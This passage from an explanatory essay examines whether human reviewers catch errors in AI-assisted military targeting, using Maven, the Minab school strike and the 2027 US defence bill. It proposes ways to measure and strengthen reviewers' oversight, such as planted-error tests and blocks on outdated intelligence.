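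Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces tend to blame individuals for civilian deaths even though many result from rules of engagement, standard procedures and training. Crawford wants to hold the organisation morally responsible as well. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Even if they are right, an organisation can change its procedures, and punishing one approver may reduce the pressure to do so.

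### Which arguments survive a low catch rate

If a reviewer receives 1,000 target nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and catches only five of the wrong ones, the argument that human reviewers supply knowledge the system lacks largely fails for that reviewer. An officer whose local knowledge revealed wrong targets would have caught more of them. The argument still holds if the few errors caught were the deadliest. It also holds for knowledge of how a strike would affect allies or peace talks, because that knowledge helps decide whether to hit genuine targets.

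The argument from proportionality still holds for the 900 correct nominations. Even if the reviewer misses the software's errors, someone has to decide whether each of those strikes is worth the civilian deaths it would cause. For the 95 errors that got through, this judgement is worthless because the expected military advantage does not exist. If only a quarter of the nominations had been correct, the same reviewer would be weighing a nonexistent advantage in about three-quarters of the approved strikes.

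A human reviewer can also call off an attack on a correctly identified target, such as a genuine depot, because a bus has arrived or a ceasefire has begun. A test with planted errors measures only whether the reviewer recognises a wrong target, so a poor result doesn't rule out this benefit. However, a reviewer who catches few errors because of haste or old images will probably miss the bus for the same reason.

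The deterrence argument is weak, because a catch rate of 5 percent suggests either that fear of blame is not making reviewers careful or that being careful is not enough to catch the errors. Punishing reviewers is also unfair if no one in their position could see the errors.

A commander who knows that reviewers catch one error in 20 but still cites their approval as the safeguard can no longer plead good faith, so the case for holding the commander responsible becomes stronger. But an armed force could hold a commander responsible for choosing the software, the pace and the acceptable risk even if no one approved each strike. The need for a responsible human therefore does not by itself justify having a person review every nominated target.

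## How to tell whether a review works, and what is being changed

An armed force could measure how often its reviewers stop a wrong strike, and much of the data it needs already passes through its targeting software. No single figure would show whether review works, though, because a reviewer could let every error through for any of several reasons. Faas and colleagues cite a theory that people oversee AI effectively only if they have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own conduct (an exhausted reviewer may not), and want to do the job properly.

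### Six measures of a review

The most direct measure is the catch rate on planted errors, which are false nominations that a command mixes in with real ones. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The command needs many planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a reviewer rejects five out of 10, the true rate could be from about 19 to 81 percent, whereas 50 out of 100 narrows the range to about 40 to 60 percent.

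The result also depends on what kind of errors the command plants. If staff add a woman's name to a list of male fighters, most reviewers will catch it, but the command won't learn whether they would catch an outdated record. Testing for shared error takes more work. Staff could choose a former barracks that they have confirmed is now a clinic, leave the old entry in a copy of the database, and see whether any reviewer discovers the change. Reviewers may also look harder when errors are common, so a test in which one nomination in five is false will probably overstate how well they normally perform.

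The rejection rate is easy to collect, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. Suppose they reject 20 of 1,000 nominations. Those 20 could be all of the software's mistakes, or they could be 20 out of 200, in which case 180 wrong strikes go ahead. The rejection rate is 2 percent either way. To tell the two cases apart, a separate team would have to re-examine a random sample of the approved nominations using new sources.

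Software can record how long a reviewer keeps each file open, but not whether the reviewer is reading it. Average times are misleading, because a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 90 files and 50 minutes on each of another 10 averages more than five minutes per file. A command should therefore report the distribution of times. A very short time shows that the reviewer can't have studied the evidence, but a long one proves little if the reviewer's only task is to confirm that the target is a man.

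To measure access to other sources, a command needs a log of what the software used and what the reviewer opened. It can then count the approvals for which the reviewer consulted something the software had not used. This count will be too high if some of those documents share an origin with the software's sources. For example, an intelligence summary that repeats the database entry for the fuel depot would count as a second source but add no new information. To correct for this, someone has to trace each document back to the original observation and its date.

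A reviewer's power to stop a strike is harder to measure. A command can track how often reviewers halt strikes, how often superiors overrule them, and whether those who object later get worse assessments or miss promotions. Few halts could mean that reviewers had little to object to or that they were afraid to object. An exercise could help separate these explanations by giving reviewers clear evidence, late in the process, that a target is a school. If they report it and the strike still goes ahead, they were vigilant but lacked the authority to stop it.

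Errors found after strikes are the best measure of the whole process, but the slowest to collect. Investigators should examine a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about, because unreported errors otherwise count as successes. Even if investigators found no wrong targets among 100 randomly chosen strikes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or about 390 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran.

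No military is known to publish the first five of these figures for AI-assisted targeting. The US military has published some counts of the civilian deaths it acknowledges, but not the share of its targets that were wrong, and it does not release every review. Shabibi reports that after an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review of the 2019 strike in Syria that maimed the farm labourer Barakat, but never released the results. It is also getting harder to compare AI-assisted strikes with strikes made without AI. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

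### Changing the reviewer's job

Commands could withhold the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Experiments with radiologists suggest that this helps, although none of those described earlier tested the effect of the order alone. Doing this for every nomination would be slow, but a command could remove the label from one file in ten. The reviewer would look at pictures of the depot and its traffic, write down what the site is, and only then see the software's answer. The command would also learn from each disagreement that either the reviewer or the software was wrong.

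Software could also block targets whose intelligence is too old. Under a 90-day limit, for example, a target would stay blocked until an analyst confirmed the site again or a named senior officer overrode the block in writing. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike did not hold the target in this way. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began. One source told CNN that it was "obviously old info".

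No public trial has tested such a block. It would fail if the database recorded when someone last edited an entry rather than when someone last looked at the site, or if hurried staff renewed the dates without looking.

A second reviewer is much more useful with separate sources. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 errors come from a database that everyone uses. A reviewer who relies on that database and catches 90 percent of the other 60 errors lets 46 through in total. If an equally skilled colleague then checks the same database, about 41 remain. If the colleague is less skilled but has separate sources, and catches only half of the 46 errors, whether or not they come from the database, 23 remain. The pairs of students in Skitka's flight simulator watched the same instruments, which may be one reason the second person made no detectable difference.

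Showing the software's uncertainty helps only if its confidence scores are accurate. The overconfident Air Force model of 2021 would have misled anyone who trusted its display. A command should compare the scores with outcomes before showing the scores to reviewers. Even a well-tested model can give the wrong building a high confidence score if its only source is an old record. Displaying that record's date and origin is safer, because a reviewer can interpret them without trusting the model.

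Reviewers could also log their reasons for each approval, including the evidence they relied on, while the software records its version, sources and recommendation. There is little evidence that logging would help reviewers catch more targeting errors, and they might paste the same sentence into every file. A better reason to keep logs is that most of the six measures depend on them. Logs might also have shown whether Maven assisted the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars asked, the military said it could not establish this.

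### Central Command's new check

Since the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian or military. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The older image check that Albergotti's sources described depended on a reviewer noticing something odd, so a check that runs without that prompt is an improvement.

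The check's independence depends on its sources. Maven generates targets by combining open-source information with classified data such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, according to Defense One (2026). A new check that only consults the agency's record again will repeat the agency's mistakes, but one that compares the record with a new satellite image or an online listing for a school can catch them. The additional sources therefore probably matter more than the AI.

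As publicly described, the check is partly independent. It can use information missing from the original record, but it runs on the platform that helps produce the targets, and the company that builds the platform helped design the check. If nomination and the check use the same computer vision model, the model could misread the same building both times.

The check also has limited power. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and the software cannot correct the military's official databases. People still make the decision, but a wrong entry can stay in the database after the software has flagged it. Another planner could later use the same entry, as happened after an analyst noticed the Minab school in 2019.

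Staff may also look less carefully once they expect the software to flag old intelligence, as the students in Skitka's simulator missed events that their automated aid did not flag. Central Command could test for this by planting outdated records that the software misses and counting how many its staff find.

It could also run the new check on old targeting mistakes, using only information available before each strike. Success on Minab alone would prove little, because the engineers made their changes with that case in mind. The Pentagon has not published results from any such test. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has made civilian protection part of its sales pitch as it faces a divided Washington.

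### Testing people and software together

A model that does well on a benchmark can still do badly in a targeting cell. Opinio Juris argues that testers should evaluate the model together with its data, interface, users, command structure and the pace of operations. AI companies set most of their own safety standards and test their models mostly in controlled settings. These tests do not adequately measure whether an officer under pressure defers to the model.

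A joint test could run the same set of nominations, with known answers, under four conditions: people alone, software alone, people reviewing the software's output with ample time, and people reviewing it at a wartime pace. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed software would show what the reviewers add, and comparing the two speeds would show how many more errors they miss when rushed. If reviewers caught 70 percent of errors in half an hour but 20 percent in two minutes, the command could work out how many nominations its staff can handle before they stop catching many errors.

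One result published by the Pentagon shows why speed alone is a poor test of a review. Its civilian protection centre says it developed a map layer of civilian surroundings for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about those surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Opinio Juris points out that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. The tool could still be very useful, since a command that now skips this work for lack of staff might do it for every target.

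Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes a pass-or-fail test that targeting software would fail if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem, such as a red cross or red crescent, is present. Regional commanders would also have to certify, before deployment, that testers had validated the system for local aid groups and civilian conditions.

The article compares two strikes on civilian cars, one in Kabul in 2021 and one near the Lebanese border in 2023. In both cases, people had loaded water jugs into the car before the strike. The article suggests that software trained to find car bombs may have flagged the cars, though it says outsiders cannot know how the targets were chosen. Neither car is reported to have carried an emblem, so the proposed test would probably not have helped. The test would set a minimum standard for recognising the civilians who are easiest to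 identify.

The offices that could run demanding tests have lost staff or face funding cuts. The civilian protection centre went from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to the department's report. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. Under the Senate's plans, that office would check whether military AI works in realistic conditions.

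### What Congress is considering

New rules would come mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, which now covers weapon systems, to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The wording quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine includes software for operational planning, target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks, so it would cover most of what Maven does.

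The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defense bill in June. It would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase that Senator Mark Kelly promoted (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), this means being able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force, to ensure that it is lawful, and to understand the weapon's operational context. An officer could have all these abilities and still not know that a target's record was ten years old.

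Several senators introduced separate bills in May and June, and the Senate version appears to draw on most or all of them.

| Proposal | Most relevant requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| House act, section 1524 | Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support software, with rules on testing, training and audit | The Pentagon would write the standards |
| House act, section 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Whether it would count reviewers' mistakes |
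| Senate act, section 1647 | Records of target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses | How much time and information a reviewer needs |
| Schiff bill | Tests of people and machines together, with a realistic civilian presence | What result counts as a pass |
| Gillibrand bill | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Errors that the software makes with confidence |
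| Slotkin bill | An error rate no worse than a trained operator's, as a condition for waiving its ban on certain autonomous weapons | Software that only recommends targets |
| Kelly and Cotton bill | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of military personnel | Any limit on use in the meantime |

The near-miss repository could be especially useful because it would record cases like the Chinese ship, where someone caught the error and no civilian was harmed. The Senate version would also require training in how to question and override AI outputs. But it drops Slotkin's waiver, and apparently with it the only requirement in these bills to compare the system's error rate with a human operator's. Removing the waiver makes the ban on autonomous weapons stricter, but decision-support software still has no numerical standard to meet.

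None of the Senate bills specifies how much time a reviewer should have or which independent sources the reviewer should see. Just Security points out that the bills also do not address the pace of operations or systematically require an assessment of the risk to civilians before deployment. The Foreign Policy In Focus essay objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

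Pressure on Congress continued into the autumn. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the 16 September hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in the defence act. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Officials can answer a general question about human control by citing a policy, but they would find it harder to deflect a request for the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, or for the number of strikes that reviewers stopped last year.

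By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate version had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A later House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. A compromise can drop or rewrite provisions from either version, and the sections described above are not binding unless they remain in an act that both chambers pass and the president signs.

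### Secrecy, delay and missed targets

Armed forces have a good reason to keep some of these measures secret, because an enemy who learned that reviewers seldom question a certain kind of evidence could fake that evidence. But an overall catch rate, published months later, would reveal much less than a list of the errors that reviewers miss, and cleared members of Congress could see the details. The Pentagon has already published how many targets it struck and how much time its software saved, so it cannot easily argue that every performance figure is too sensitive to release.

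The objection about delay is stronger for some types of target than others. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general David Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against an opponent such as China, given the pace and scale of such a war. His doubt is reasonable for mobile missile launchers, which may move before a second reviewer can check the target. The argument is much weaker for fixed sites that planners have studied for months. Testing reviewers with planted false nominations would also take little time. If 2 percent of 300 daily nominations were planted, and each took half an hour to review, the tests would take three hours of staff time a day.

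Blocking targets that rely on old intelligence would be more disruptive, because it would also delay strikes on genuine targets. Suppose a command has 1,000 planned targets, of which 200 have old records and 10 of those 200 are wrong. If analysts can recheck only half of the 200 before the war starts, the other 100 stay blocked, of which on average 95 are genuine and five are wrong. Sparing the five may be worth the delay if the genuine targets are warehouses. The choice is much harder if they are air-defence radars that could shoot down the first wave of aircraft. Analysts could reduce this problem by checking the radars first.

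Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, supports oversight by Congress but warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine that unnecessary controls could lead to missed opportunities. He expects restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improves. Regular testing would help, because a command could relax a rule when the measured error rate fell and tighten it again if the rate rose.

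How much a missed target matters also depends on what striking it would have achieved. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nearly nine months and more than 13,000 strikes after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. That does not show that any particular target was unimportant, but a commander who rejects stricter review because it would mean fewer strikes should be able to explain what the additional strikes would accomplish.
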